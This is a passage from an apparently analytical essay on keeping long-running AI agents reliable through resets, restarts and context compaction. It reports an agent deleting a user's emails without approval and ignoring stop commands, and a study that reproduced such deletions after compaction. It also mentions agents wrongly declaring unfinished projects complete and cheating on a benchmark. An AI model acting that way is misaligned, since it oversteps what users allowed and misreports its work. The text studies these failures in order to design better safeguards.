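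Dependence can also come from the job itself, and two studies of repeated attempts suggest that this is common. Khanal and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same tasks systematically violated the assumption of independence. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools, only 22.5% of model-task pairs had mixed results, while in the rest the model always succeeded or always failed. If each attempt had independently had a 50% chance of success, about half of the pairs would have had mixed results after only two attempts.

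The formula can then be too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on the question. Suppose that one job in four contains a trap that makes every session fail, and that sessions never fail on the other jobs. A single session has a 75% chance of success. If sessions were independent, three in a row would all succeed 42% of the time. The actual figure is 75%, because all three succeed on any job without a trap. An operator who restarts the agent after each failure needs only one success. If sessions were independent, at least one of three would succeed 98% of the time, but the actual figure is again 75%, because resets do not help on jobs with a trap.

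State that survives a reset also affects the uptime calculation, which assumes that the agent works normally after each repair. If the cause of the failure is in the notes or the environment, the new session may fail again almost immediately, and the time lost to one fault could be many times the repair time r.

Lindqvist describes Frank Proschan's study of air-conditioning failures on 17 Boeing 720 aircraft. Each aircraft seemed to have its own constant failure rate, but the pooled rate seemed to fall with time because the data mixed aircraft with different rates. Mixing easy and hard jobs can create the same appearance of improvement.

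Proschan could tell this because he had repeated failures from many aircraft. According to Lindqvist, the history of a single system is not really enough to distinguish a system that has always been prone to failure from one that earlier events have made so. An operator with one long-running agent has the same problem. A series of failures after successive resets might mean that the job is hard, or that an early mistake is still in the notes. Starting several copies of the agent on the same job with clean notes would help show which, since the copies would also fail if the job were hard.

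## Resets that end stuck runs and clear failed attempts

Resets can end failures as well as prevent them. If an agent starts repeating a useless command on Friday night, it may continue until someone looks at it on Monday. A scheduled reset could stop it within hours. This benefit could justify resets even for agents whose risk of failure stays constant or falls over time.

### Silent failures

Suppose that an agent fails at a constant rate, λ, of 0.05 per hour, or once in every 20 hours of correct work on average. Nobody detects the failures. Each one lasts until the next reset, which takes c = 0.1 hours and always cures it. The agent works correctly for an average of (1 − e^(−λτ))/λ hours per cycle, and every cycle lasts τ + c hours whether or not the agent fails, so

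availability = (1 − e^(−λτ)) / (λ(τ + c)).

| Reset interval | Time spent on resets | Time spent in a failed state | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 16.7% | 1.0% | 82.3% |
| 2 hours | 4.8% | 4.6% | 90.6% |
| 8 hours | 1.2% | 17.4% | 81.4% |
| 24 hours | 0.4% | 41.6% | 58.0% |
| No resets | 0% | tends to 100% | tends to 0% |

Without resets, the agent works for 20 hours on average and then never works again.

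The best interval balances the two kinds of lost time. In a short cycle, the chance of a failure is about λτ. A failure comes halfway through the cycle on average, so it wastes about τ/2 hours. The share of time lost to failures is therefore about λτ/2, and the share lost to resets is about c/τ. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, which gives

best interval ≈ √(2c/λ).

For this agent the approximation gives two hours, and the exact answer is 1.97 hours.

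These resets limit how long each failure lasts but don't prevent any failures, because the agent still fails 0.05 times per hour of correct work. If the harness detected every failure immediately, scheduled resets would lower this agent's uptime, as they would for any agent with a constant hazard.

Silent failures can make resets worthwhile even when the hazard falls with age. The agent with k = 0.7 and η = 10 hours did best without scheduled resets when its failures were detected immediately. If nobody detects its failures, its availability tends to zero without resets, while resetting it about every 65 minutes gives 81% availability.

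A fast enough monitor could replace the schedule. Suppose it detects each failure after an average of D hours and then triggers a reset. With a constant hazard, availability is 1/(1 + λ(D + c)). This equals the availability under the best schedule when D equals the best reset interval. In the example, a monitor that detects failures in less than 1.97 hours on average would do better than any fixed schedule.

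A reset fixes a failure only if the cause is in the context. If one failure in ten came from a false entry in the agent's notes, which every new session reads, the agent would get permanently stuck after an average of 200 hours of correct work, or about nine days with resets every two hours. The availability formula also doesn't count damage the agent does while it is failing. If the agent spends an hour sending customers wrong invoices, a reset stops it from sending more but doesn't undo the ones already sent.

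A reset might cure loops, because the context can sustain them. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested small language models that had made a faulty tool call and received an error message. The models were about 28 times as likely to repeat a call word for word after it had failed twice as after it had failed once, and about 56 times as likely after three failures. The context may sustain idling too, which would fit the finding that hourly resets helped the island agents stay active.

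### Starting a task over

A more drastic remedy is a cold restart, in which the agent abandons its attempt and begins the task again from the original instructions, with no handoff. This can save a lot of time if attempts occasionally take far longer than usual.

Suppose that an attempt finishes in one hour with probability 0.6 and otherwise takes 100 hours. Without restarts, the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 100, or 40.6 hours. If the operator stops every attempt after one hour and starts again, the agent needs 1/0.6 attempts on average and finishes in about 1.7 hours. In general, if X is the time an uninterrupted attempt would take, a cutoff of τ hours gives

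mean time to completion = (mean of the smaller of X and τ) / (probability that X ≤ τ).

This is the formula for the mean time to first failure under perfect resets, with completion in place of failure. An operator wants failure to come late but completion to come early, so preventive resets help only if the failure rate rises with age. Cold restarts help when the completion rate falls with age, because a new attempt is then more likely to finish soon than one that has already run for a long time. If the rate is constant, neither kind of restart changes these averages.

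In *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms*, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993) studied when to abandon an attempt and restart an algorithm that always gives a correct answer but takes a random amount of time to find it. They proved that if the distribution of running times is known, the best strategy is to use the same cutoff for every attempt. For unknown distributions, they proposed cutoffs of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which spend roughly equal total time on attempts of each length. The expected total time of this strategy exceeds the best possible by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the best time.

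Pal and Reuveni showed in *First Passage Under Restart* (2016) that a fixed cutoff is also best in continuous time. With a random cutoff, the mean completion time is a weighted average of the means for fixed cutoffs, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

They also use a simple test for whether restarts can help. Let m be the mean time of an uninterrupted attempt and σ its standard deviation. If restarts happen at random at a very low rate u, the mean completion time is approximately

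m + u(m² − σ²)/2.

Restarts therefore shorten the task if σ is greater than m. In the example, σ is 48.5 hours and m is 40.6, so even rare, badly timed restarts would save time.

*The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting* (2021) explains this condition using the average time left in an attempt that is checked at a random moment. A random check is more likely to fall within a long attempt than a short one, and the average remaining time is (m² + σ²)/(2m). In the example this is 49.3 hours, so an attempt already under way has more time left on average than a new one would take. The paper also covers restarts that themselves take time.

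A well-chosen cutoff can help even if σ is smaller than m. If the slow attempts took three hours instead of 100, m would be 1.8 hours and σ would be less than one hour. Restarting after one hour would reduce the average slightly, to 1.7 hours.

All these results assume that every attempt draws its running time from the same distribution. Suppose instead that 60% of tasks always take one hour and 40% always take 100 hours. The distribution of running times across all tasks is the same as before, but a one-hour cutoff now doesn't help with the easy tasks and prevents the agent from ever finishing the hard ones.

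Studies of coding agents show how easy it is to confuse these two cases. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, and *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found the same pattern for all 19 agents it examined. This pattern alone doesn't justify stopping long runs early, because harder tasks both take longer and fail more often, so a long run may only mean that the task is hard. When the second study compared successful and failed agents on the same task, the successful ones took about 10% more steps. That result is also hard to interpret, because it compares different agents, and more capable ones may work for longer.

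Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, tested cold restarts more directly with 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents. They replayed policies that stopped some runs early and replaced them with another recorded attempt at the same task. Both attempts had to fit within one token budget, so restarting 20,000 tokens into a 75,000-token budget left 55,000 for the second attempt. Letting the original run continue solved more tasks than restarting in 216 of the 224 combinations of budget and stopping rule.

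Nearly all runs were still active at 20,000 tokens, so completion before then was very unlikely. Restarting at that point returned the agent to a stage where it had almost no chance of finishing soon, whereas restarts help when a new run has a good chance of finishing soon. There was also almost no sign early in a run of whether it would succeed. When Srinivasan and colleagues compared a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, their predictors picked the successful one about half the time, no better than chance.

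Using a trained predictor to choose which runs to restart solved up to 1.98 percentage points more tasks than choosing them at random. Almost all of this gain came from not restarting runs on easy tasks. Choosing between good and bad attempts at the same task contributed between −0.11 and +0.24 points.

A cold restart also discards work that may be almost finished. *SWE-Residual* (2026) collected failed attempts that agents had submitted as complete. For one set of programming tasks, the median attempt passed 98.4% of the tests, and about half failed only one to three tests. Restart theory also has a limit when applied to agents, because an attempt can finish with a wrong answer, as these did. The operator therefore needs a reliable way to recognise success.

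Keeping the code while clearing the context may therefore work better than starting from nothing. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when a coding agent was going to fail. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. With one agent model, the success rate was 66.6% without restarts and 66.8% when the agent restarted from nothing after a predicted failure. It rose to 71.8% when the new session could also inspect the old session's code changes and choose whether to apply them. The new session received no summary of the old conversation, because the researchers had noticed that long summaries led the agent to continue its earlier faulty reasoning.

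### Yang's model of contaminated retries

An agent that fails and tries again often keeps the failed attempt in its context. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models the harm this might do. A task consists of T tool calls, and an attempt succeeds only if all of them do. On the first attempt, each call fails with probability ε₀. After a failed attempt, the context is contaminated, and each call fails with a higher probability, ε₁. The chances that a first attempt and a later attempt succeed are therefore

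p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T.

To fail K times in a row, the agent has to fail once with a clean context and K − 1 times with a contaminated one. The chance of succeeding within K attempts is

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1).

Yang applies this to results from Verdent, which sells a coding agent. In Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, the agent resolved 76.1% of the issues on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent, the second figure should have been 98.6%. Yang's formula gives 81.2% if later attempts succeed only 11.3% of the time. Assuming each task takes eight tool calls, this means contamination raises the error rate per call from 3.4% to 23.9%, a 7.1-fold increase.

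Yang takes p₀ directly from the first figure and fits the one free parameter, p₁, to the second, so the close fit is not evidence for the model. The formula would have fitted any result between 76.1% and 98.6% equally well. The ratio also depends on the assumed number of calls, although not very strongly, and would be 7.8 with 40 calls.

It is also unclear whether the context was contaminated. Yang treats the three attempts as sharing a context, but Verdent describes them only as "consecutive attempts on the same issue", compares them to developers' "trials and rollbacks", and doesn't mention keeping the failed attempt in the context. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

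Differences in difficulty could explain Verdent's results without any contamination. If the agent has a 93.7% chance per attempt of resolving each of 81.2% of the issues, and no chance of resolving the rest, it will resolve 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, whether or not its context is cleared between attempts.

The clustering that Srinivasan and colleagues measured supports this explanation. In their four groups of runs, the correlation between the outcomes of attempts at the same task was between 0.71 and 0.82. If each issue has its own chance of being solved, and these chances follow a beta distribution (a standard family of curves for probabilities), then with correlations in that range, an agent that solves 76.1% of issues on the first attempt would solve between 81.1% and 83.7% at least once in three fresh attempts. Verdent's 81.2% falls within this range. The correlations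 come from other agents and a different set of tasks, but the calculation shows that ordinary differences in difficulty are large enough to produce the whole gap.

Yang's comparison with clean retries also supports this. Two other coding agents started every attempt fresh, so a failed attempt could not contaminate the next one.

| Agent | First attempt | Predicted within five attempts if independent | Observed within five attempts |
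|---|---|---|---|
| USEagent | 33.2% | 86.7% | 49.5% |
| OpenHands | 26.8% | 79.0% | 44.1% |

These results fall short of the prediction by 37 and 35 points, compared with 17 for Verdent. Yang attributes the larger gaps to differences in task difficulty and the smaller one to contamination, but offers no way to tell these causes apart. Applying the formula to the clean retries would also indicate contamination. With eight calls per task, the formula implies that the error rate per call rose 2.2-fold for USEagent and 1.9-fold for OpenHands after a failure, even though neither had the failed attempt in its context.

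Yang also tries to find the best number of calls per attempt when the agent has a total budget of B calls and can make K = B/T attempts. The model's probability of failure is (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1), but Yang minimises a different expression:

(1 − ε₀)^T × (1 − ε₁)^K.

This is the chance that T calls at the normal error rate and K calls at the higher one all succeed, not the chance that every attempt fails. The proof also contains a sign error, so the recommended value of T maximizes this expression.

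Following the theorem can greatly reduce an agent's chance of success. With a budget of 80 calls and the error rates fitted to Verdent's results, the recommended length is about 25 calls per attempt. Under Yang's own model, the agent would then succeed about 43% of the time, compared with 92% with eight calls per attempt. The shortest possible attempt is always best in the model, because it is more likely to succeed and leaves room for more attempts. That isn't useful advice either, since an agent can't choose how many steps a task requires.

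The formula for success within K attempts is correct if its assumptions hold, and it is a useful reminder that retries are rarely independent. Yang's claim that clearing the context always helps is also true within the model. The published proof reverses an inequality, but the result follows almost immediately from the assumption that a failed attempt makes the next one worse. Testing whether failed attempts have this effect, and measuring its size, requires experiments that vary the context while keeping the tasks the same.

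### Retries with and without the failed attempt

Gumaan's experiments on six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, support part of Yang's assumption. After a faulty call failed, the average probability that a model would choose it from four options rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of this increase came from having the call in the context, since replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement left about 83% of the effect.

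However, deleting the failed call made the agents more repetitive. Gumaan compared several harnesses on 24 office tasks, using one 0.5-billion-parameter model.

| What the harness did after a failed call | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error message | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Deleted both | 80% | 67% | 33% |
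| Replaced them with a short description of the failure | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Kept both and told the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |

The model always chose the most likely next token, so it made the same mistake whenever it received the same context. Deleting the failure restored the context that had caused it. An agent that samples its output at random would sometimes do something different, so this result doesn't apply to all agents. With only 24 tasks, the differences in tasks solved are also uncertain.

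Scheduled resets could have the same problem. If an agent is stuck because its instructions lead it to a bad command, a reset that restores those instructions but leaves out any record of the failure may send it back into the same loop. A handoff that describes what failed, without copying the failed command, would give the agent a reason to try something else in the new session.

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, ran a larger comparison with models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. After a tool call failed, the model had to repeat it, correct it, or stop and tell the user, depending on the error. In two of the conditions, the model received the same note, which described the failure and recommended what to do next. One of these conditions kept the original call and its result in the history, and the other removed them.

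Removing the failed call lowered the share of correct next actions by 3.8 percentage points in a group of smaller models and 1.9 points in a group of larger ones. Both differences were within the five-point margin the researchers had set in advance for treating the two conditions as equivalent. These results don't show the large benefit that Yang's model predicts from clearing the context. However, the experiment didn't test a completely clean context, because the note still quoted the failed call and its error message.

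The placement of the note mattered much more for some models, so a context edit that works for one model can break another. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after a permanent error only 2% of the time when the harness removed the failed call and added the note to the user's earlier message. It stopped 95% of the time with the ordinary history, and 100% of the time when the harness kept the failed call and put the note in a new message.

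Woo and colleagues also inserted errors into histories from real coding sessions and tested one model from each group. Qwen3.6-27B chose the right action 57.8% of the time with the failed call still in its history and 45.6% without it. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did so 55.6% of the time with the failed call and 51.1% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They inserted the errors at 30 points in only six sessions, so even the result for Qwen3.6-27B is tentative.

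Fresh retries can be independent when the attempts face similar difficulties. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) tested models that write programs to control a robot, with up to six attempts at each of 700 scenes. The first attempt succeeded 19.3% of the time. If attempts were independent at that rate, 72.4% of runs would succeed within six tries, and plain resampling reached 73.1%.

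Adding a fixed template of guidance to the retries raised overall success to 90.1%. When the model received the guidance from the start, it succeeded on the first attempt 36.9% of the time and within six attempts 92.4% of the time. The study also changed the wording of the initial instruction, so the guidance may not account for the whole improvement. But the gain on first attempts cannot have come from clearing or keeping failed attempts, because there were none yet.

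## What is lost when continuity is broken

Emptying the context removes useful information along with the mistakes. Gumaan's agents, for example, repeated failed tool calls more often after the harness had deleted those calls from the context. Resets help only if enough of what the agent has learned carries over to the next session.

### What a new session may be missing

An agent has to write its handoff before it knows what the next session will need. Anthropic gives this as a reason why irreversible decisions about what to keep can lead to failures, and *Beyond Compaction* (2026) adds that reading a summary is not enough to find its errors. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software project that accepts at most 100 requests per minute from each IP address, a fact that an agent could easily leave out. Nobody needs that number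 until a customer's requests start to fail, and then it may fully explain why.

Agents can also forget that they or their users rejected an option, or why. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, gave a model the rule "Never use Redis for caching despite its popularity". Redis is a widely used data store, so an agent that has lost this rule is quite likely to propose Redis again. An agent that keeps the rule but loses the reason can't tell when the rule no longer makes sense, for example if the team rejected Redis because of its price and the price later fell.

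In *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, ericfode summarises Anthropic's observation that agents trying to build a whole application at once ran out of context partway through and left half-finished, undocumented code that did not work. In some later sessions, agents found how much code already existed and wrongly declared the project finished.

An agent can also lose skills it has developed for its particular job. For example, one island agent took far longer to land a block on the Spire without its note about jumping before a throw. Summaries can also lose recent discoveries. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), they often compress what an agent has just worked out as heavily as everything else, and the agent then uses time and tokens to work it out again.

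A commitment to another person may be recorded only in the conversation, as the promise to the caterer was in the earlier example. If the handoff omitted that promise, the new session would have no sign that anyone was waiting.

In a new session, an agent can repair some of these losses more easily than others. If it runs unfinished code, it will probably notice that the code doesn't work. If someone asks for a missing number, it may realise it doesn't know the answer. But an agent that has lost a prohibition or a promise has no reason to look for it.

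### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. The agent started deleting them without her approval, and Yue described running to her computer to stop it (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, *Fortune*).

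Yue blamed compaction, writing that the instruction had worked on a small test inbox but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. No independent investigation appears to have confirmed this, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes even the deletion attempt only as reported. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had also removed instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files and thought she might have missed one. A screenshot on software developer Simon Willison's blog shows the agent carrying on as she told it three times in three minutes to stop. Losing the original instruction doesn't explain why the agent ignored these new ones.

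Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with OpenAI's openly available model gpt-oss-120b. They told the agent to suggest email deletions but not to act until told to. After 100,000 tokens, they compacted its history and prompted it to resume with a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

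The message to continue came only after compaction, so it may have contributed to the increase. Comparing the summaries is more informative. The agent deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions whose summaries kept the instruction (8%), and in 28 of the 75 whose summaries left it out (37%).

Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The reduction may have been limited because the summary could also change the goal. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary listed the task as deleting promotional emails and spam.

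### How much summaries retain

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured what summaries preserve in two settings. One was ProgramBench, which tests whether an agent can rebuild an existing program. Its instructions contain three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original, use the internet or submit work derived from the original. The other was a set of 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. In the ProgramBench runs, the summary went into an empty context with the harness's standing instructions, so it worked like a handoff.

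The table compares these results with those of three other studies. Zahn and Chana tested the project rules, Dennis and colleagues tested the questions about software projects, and Wang and colleagues tested the instructions inserted into long histories.

| What the agent needed to keep | Kept after one compaction | Kept after several |
|---|---|---|
| 20 unusual project rules | 91% | 46% after three |
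| 269 users' instructions in real coding sessions | 81% | not measured |
| Three rules against cheating | 69% | 36% after ten, 12% after 30 |
| Answers to 1,146 questions about software projects | 43% | 37% after three |
| 15 instructions inserted into long histories | 17% on average | not measured |

How much is lost depends partly on the kind of information. In the real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary mainly keeps what it needs to continue. It can continue without a prohibition, but may then do something the user has forbidden. The prompt for the ProgramBench summaries contained an explicit instruction to include constraints that should persist, but the models still left many out.

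Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules against cheating, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The 17% partly reflects how Wang and colleagues built their test. For the chat version, they joined about 128 separate conversations into each history and usually put the instruction in the first one. A summary might omit it because the subject had changed many times since. But they also tested 126 constraints that occurred naturally in programming task descriptions, and no method kept more than 28.6% of those.

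Dennis and colleagues generated ten long conversations about software projects, summarised each to about a sixth of its length, added some 60,000 tokens of new work on the same project, and asked a small model questions about the original conversation. They then repeated the process twice. The model answered 90% of the questions correctly with the full original conversation, 43% after the first summary, and 12% with no context. Some of the fall from 90% to 43% may be due to the new material, because the model had to find the answers among much more text.

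Summarizing lost more of the lessons from earlier mistakes than of users' preferences. After three summaries, the model answered 36% of questions about those lessons correctly, down from 93%. Accuracy on preferences fell from 91% to 62%, but the model could guess 32% of those answers with no context. Accuracy was lowest on facts about particular projects, where it fell from 89% to 32%.

In another test, Zahn and Chana compressed 2,000 facts about drugs into a summary of about 3,000 characters and reported that the model could still answer 40% of their questions. The summary can't have contained 800 separate facts, since that would leave fewer than four characters for each. When the summary did not contain an answer, the model responded that it lacked the information and never made up a value. But after losing project rules, it continued confidently and broke them.

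### Effects on task success

Losing information doesn't always lower an agent's score. Salle and colleagues tested this by triggering compaction at different context lengths, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the shorter lengths, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex compacted their contexts 15 to 28 times per run on average. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed on ProgramBench or PaperBench, a test in which agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers. But GPT-5.3-Codex's PaperBench score fell from about 0.60 when compaction was rare to 0.38 when it was frequent.

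Each of these PaperBench scores comes from at most six runs, two for each of three papers, so only large differences mean much. Two changes to how the summaries were made still had large effects on some models. Removing the model's earlier reasoning before it wrote the summary lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43, perhaps because the reasoning explained earlier decisions, but did not lower the score of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex. Having a smaller, cheaper model write the summaries lowered GPT-5.4's score by the same amount and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18, but again left Claude Opus 4.6's about the same.

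Salle and colleagues argue that such tests are unusually forgiving because the goal stays the same, no user adds instructions along the way, and the agent can recover most of its progress by rereading its own files. A person who works with an agent for a week, by contrast, often changes the plan in conversation. An agent may also break rules without lowering its test score, since a copied program can pass every test. In these runs, however, the agents that cheated began before the first compaction, so losing the rules did not cause them to start.

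These results suggest that a strong model with good files can often resume a coding task. They are much less reassuring about instructions and promises, which may exist only in the conversation.

### How losses compound

Small losses compound if each new summary replaces the old one. If every summary keeps 98% of the facts the agent still needs, the share left after n resets is 0.98^n. That is 82% after ten resets and 55% after 30, the number of hourly sessions in the island experiment. An agent that resets every two hours for a week has 84 resets and keeps 18%. For it to keep 90% over that week, each summary would have to retain 99.87% of the facts.

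Actual losses do not follow such a regular pattern. In the study by Dennis and colleagues, agents kept about 40% of their knowledge after one summary, after correction for the 12% of questions the model could answer with no context. At that rate, they would have kept only 6% after three summaries, but they kept 32%. Facts probably differ in how prominent they are, so those that survive one summary have a better chance of surviving the next. In Zahn and Chana's study, by contrast, the first summary lost only 9% of the project rules, but the second lost about a third of those that remained.

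The rules against cheating seem to disappear most steadily, with 69% left after one compaction and 12% after thirty. But this comparison pools models that compact at different rates. If GPT-5.3-Codex, which omits the most rules, accounts for many of the later compactions, the average would fall even if no individual model got worse.

Shorter cycles mean more summaries, but each summary has less to cover. In one scenario Wang and colleagues studied, the better methods retained about 90% of instructions when the context was 10,000 tokens long, and far fewer at 100,000. If the loss per summary were proportional to context length, halving the reset interval would leave the total loss roughly unchanged. However, Wang and colleagues measured single compactions, so we can't tell from their results what happens over a whole job.

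Storing the original text avoids the compounding loss from repeated summarizing. An append-only log, to which the harness adds entries without changing old ones, contains the same facts after 30 resets as after one, but the agent still has to find them. If its searches succeed 95% of the time, the log becomes more reliable after three resets than a summary that keeps 98% of its facts at each rewrite, because the summary has then kept only about 94%.

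*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) compares repeated summarising with retrieval of the original text. A small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, read a long document in pieces and had to remember twelve facts. When it repeatedly replaced its memory with a new summary, it recalled between 33% and 56% of them, and did worst when it summarised most often. When the software kept the original pieces and retrieved the relevant one for each question, the model recalled about 95%, regardless of the number of compactions. A stronger model would probably write better summaries.

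In contrast, Salle and colleagues found no benefit from saving the full history to a file and telling the agent where it was. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench even fell from 0.38 to 0.24. In the experiment with twelve facts, every question triggered a search, but a working agent has to realise that something is missing before it opens the file. In Salle's tests, the agent's other files also already contained most of what it needed. An archive is therefore a poor safeguard against forgetting a prohibition unless the harness looks up the prohibition automatically.

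### Copying instructions instead of summarising them

The simplest way to protect an instruction is to copy it word for word instead of summarizing it. *RECAP* (2026) does this with the original task. Its harness prompts the model to write a handoff summary for another agent, covering progress, decisions, constraints, remaining steps and important data. The new context contains the original task, this summary, and the agent's latest action with its result.

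This protects only the instructions the user gave at the start. Wang and colleagues propose a method that also covers later ones. A small language model reads each message from the user and adds any lasting constraints to a list. After every compaction, the harness attaches the whole list to the summary.

The lists contained between 90% and 95% of the inserted instructions. To check whether this affected behaviour, Wang and colleagues asked models to choose between two actions, one of which broke the instruction. Models that received only the summary chose correctly about 54% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from random guessing. Models that also received the list chose correctly between 93% and 96% of the time.

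The method would miss the promise to the caterer, because the small model reads only what the user writes and the agent made that promise itself. A harness could keep a second list of commitments from the agent's outgoing messages, each with the person's name and the due date. If the user later lifts a restriction, a list that only grows will contain both the restriction and its withdrawal, and the agent will have to work out which applies.

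### Anthropic's initializer and progress file

An agent starting a new session needs to know the state of the work as well as its instructions. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents*, published in November 2025, describes a way to pass on this state in a large programming project. One agent sets up the project, and a series of others carry it out.

1. In the first session, an initializer agent turns the user's request into a set of files. According to AI Engineer (2026), these are a list of features, a progress file, a script that prepares the software to run, and a repository in Git, a system that records successive versions of code. The list also records whether each feature passes its tests.
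2. Every later session starts a coding agent with an empty context. It reads the progress file and the Git history to find out what earlier sessions did.
3. The coding agent works on one feature at a time. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) notes that it can test features by operating the application in a web browser.
4. Before the session ends, the agent leaves the code in a clean state and updates the progress file for its successor.

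Each part addresses a particular loss. The feature list makes it harder for a new session to mistake a half-built application for a finished one, because the missing features are still marked as failing. Working on one feature at a time limits how much unfinished code a session can leave behind, and the Git history lets the next session restore an earlier version if the latest one is broken. The progress file can record what isn't obvious from the code, such as why an approach failed.

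The format of the files also matters. Anthropic stored the feature list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it in that format. An agent that can freely rewrite its own list of requirements might remove the difficult ones.

The method suits software because a project can be divided into features, and each can often be tested. A negotiation or an investigation has no equivalent of a passing test, so its handoff relies more on the agent's own account. The files also preserve only what someone writes in them, so the next session won't find the reason for rejecting Redis in the progress file unless it was recorded there.

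### A session log outside the context

In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani estimates that a developer can build a basic long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a JSON file. He thinks most of what the large companies add is meant to make the agent recoverable, secure and easy to observe. One example is Managed Agents, the hosted service whose crash recovery was described earlier.

The session log, which is stored outside the context window, lets a new harness resume after a crash and lets a running agent retrieve parts of its own history. The context contains only the history the model needs for its next step. If the agent later needs something else, it can request a section of the log by position, for example to read on from where it last stopped, review the events just before an error, or reread a user's instructions before an important action. The harness can reorganise or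 shorten these events before passing them to the model, while the log itself stays complete.

Keeping a log of events outside the context lets the harness remove what the model doesn't need now while keeping it available for later. Compaction usually combines removing something from the context with discarding it for good. Anthropic separated the two because it could not predict how future models would need their context arranged. A developer can later replace the method for choosing events and apply the new one to old logs.

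A log records everything that happened, including failed attempts and false conclusions. These can't influence a new session as long as they stay out of its context, but the agent may bring them back when it searches the log for something else.

### Saving and clearing

A context reset usually involves both saving state and clearing it, but these are separate operations. Saving protects work against a crash, and clearing removes old material from the context. A harness can save state to a log every few minutes and let the same session continue.

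Young's rule gives an approximate answer to how often a program should save. Let δ be the time a save takes and M the average time between crashes. If the program saves every s hours, it spends about δ/s of its time on saves. A crash destroys half an interval of work on average, which costs about s/(2M) of its time. The sum is smallest when the two shares are equal, at

s = √(2δM).

With a save time of one minute and a crash every ten hours, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 600), or about 35 minutes. Saves and repeated work then take up about 5.8% of the agent's time. If a save takes one second, the best interval is about 4.5 minutes. A harness that logs each event as it happens hardly needs a save schedule.

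Frequent saves are worthwhile even if crashes happen at a constant rate, because they reduce the work each crash destroys. Preventive resets are worthwhile only if the hazard rises as the context fills. The illustrative agent would therefore save every 35 minutes and reset every 2.3 hours. An operator who does both on the same schedule must either lose more work in crashes or clear the context more often than necessary.

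Saving does not protect against mistakes that nobody has noticed. If an agent misreads a specification at 10:00 and saves its work at 10:30, the save contains the mistake. An operator who discovers it in the afternoon needs a version from before 10:00. The latest save is enough to recover from a crash, but correcting a silent failure requires a series of older saves.

### The worker, the twin and the diary

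An agent that restarts with the same model is like a worker who is replaced every morning by an identical twin who knows only what is in the worker's diary. If the diary is complete, the twin inherits all of the worker's false beliefs along with the useful knowledge; if it is empty, the twin inherits neither and knows nothing about the job. The twin may still repeat the worker's mistakes, since both have the same training and habits.

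A summary that preserves a conversation more faithfully also preserves more of its errors. Dennis and colleagues unintentionally provide an example. One lesson that a model recorded after debugging a program was that the function hmac.new() does not exist in Python's standard library, although it does. The lesson also recommends another function that works, so remembering it would do little harm, but a test of how much knowledge survives would count the false belief as a success.

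A simple model shows how these effects can pull in opposite directions. Suppose the illustrative agent resets every two hours and carries over a share q of its accumulated state, both good and bad. Let the risk per cycle, measured as cumulative hazard, be

0.04(1 + q)/(1 − q) + 0.1(1 − q)².

The first term is the risk from accumulated errors. It follows from the type II model described earlier, with q as the restoration factor, once the agent's virtual age after each reset has settled. The second term is an invented penalty for lost knowledge, which is 0.1 if the agent starts with nothing and falls to zero if it keeps everything.

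| Share carried over (q) | Risk from old errors | Risk from lost knowledge | Total risk per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.140 |
| 0.15 | 0.054 | 0.072 | 0.126 |
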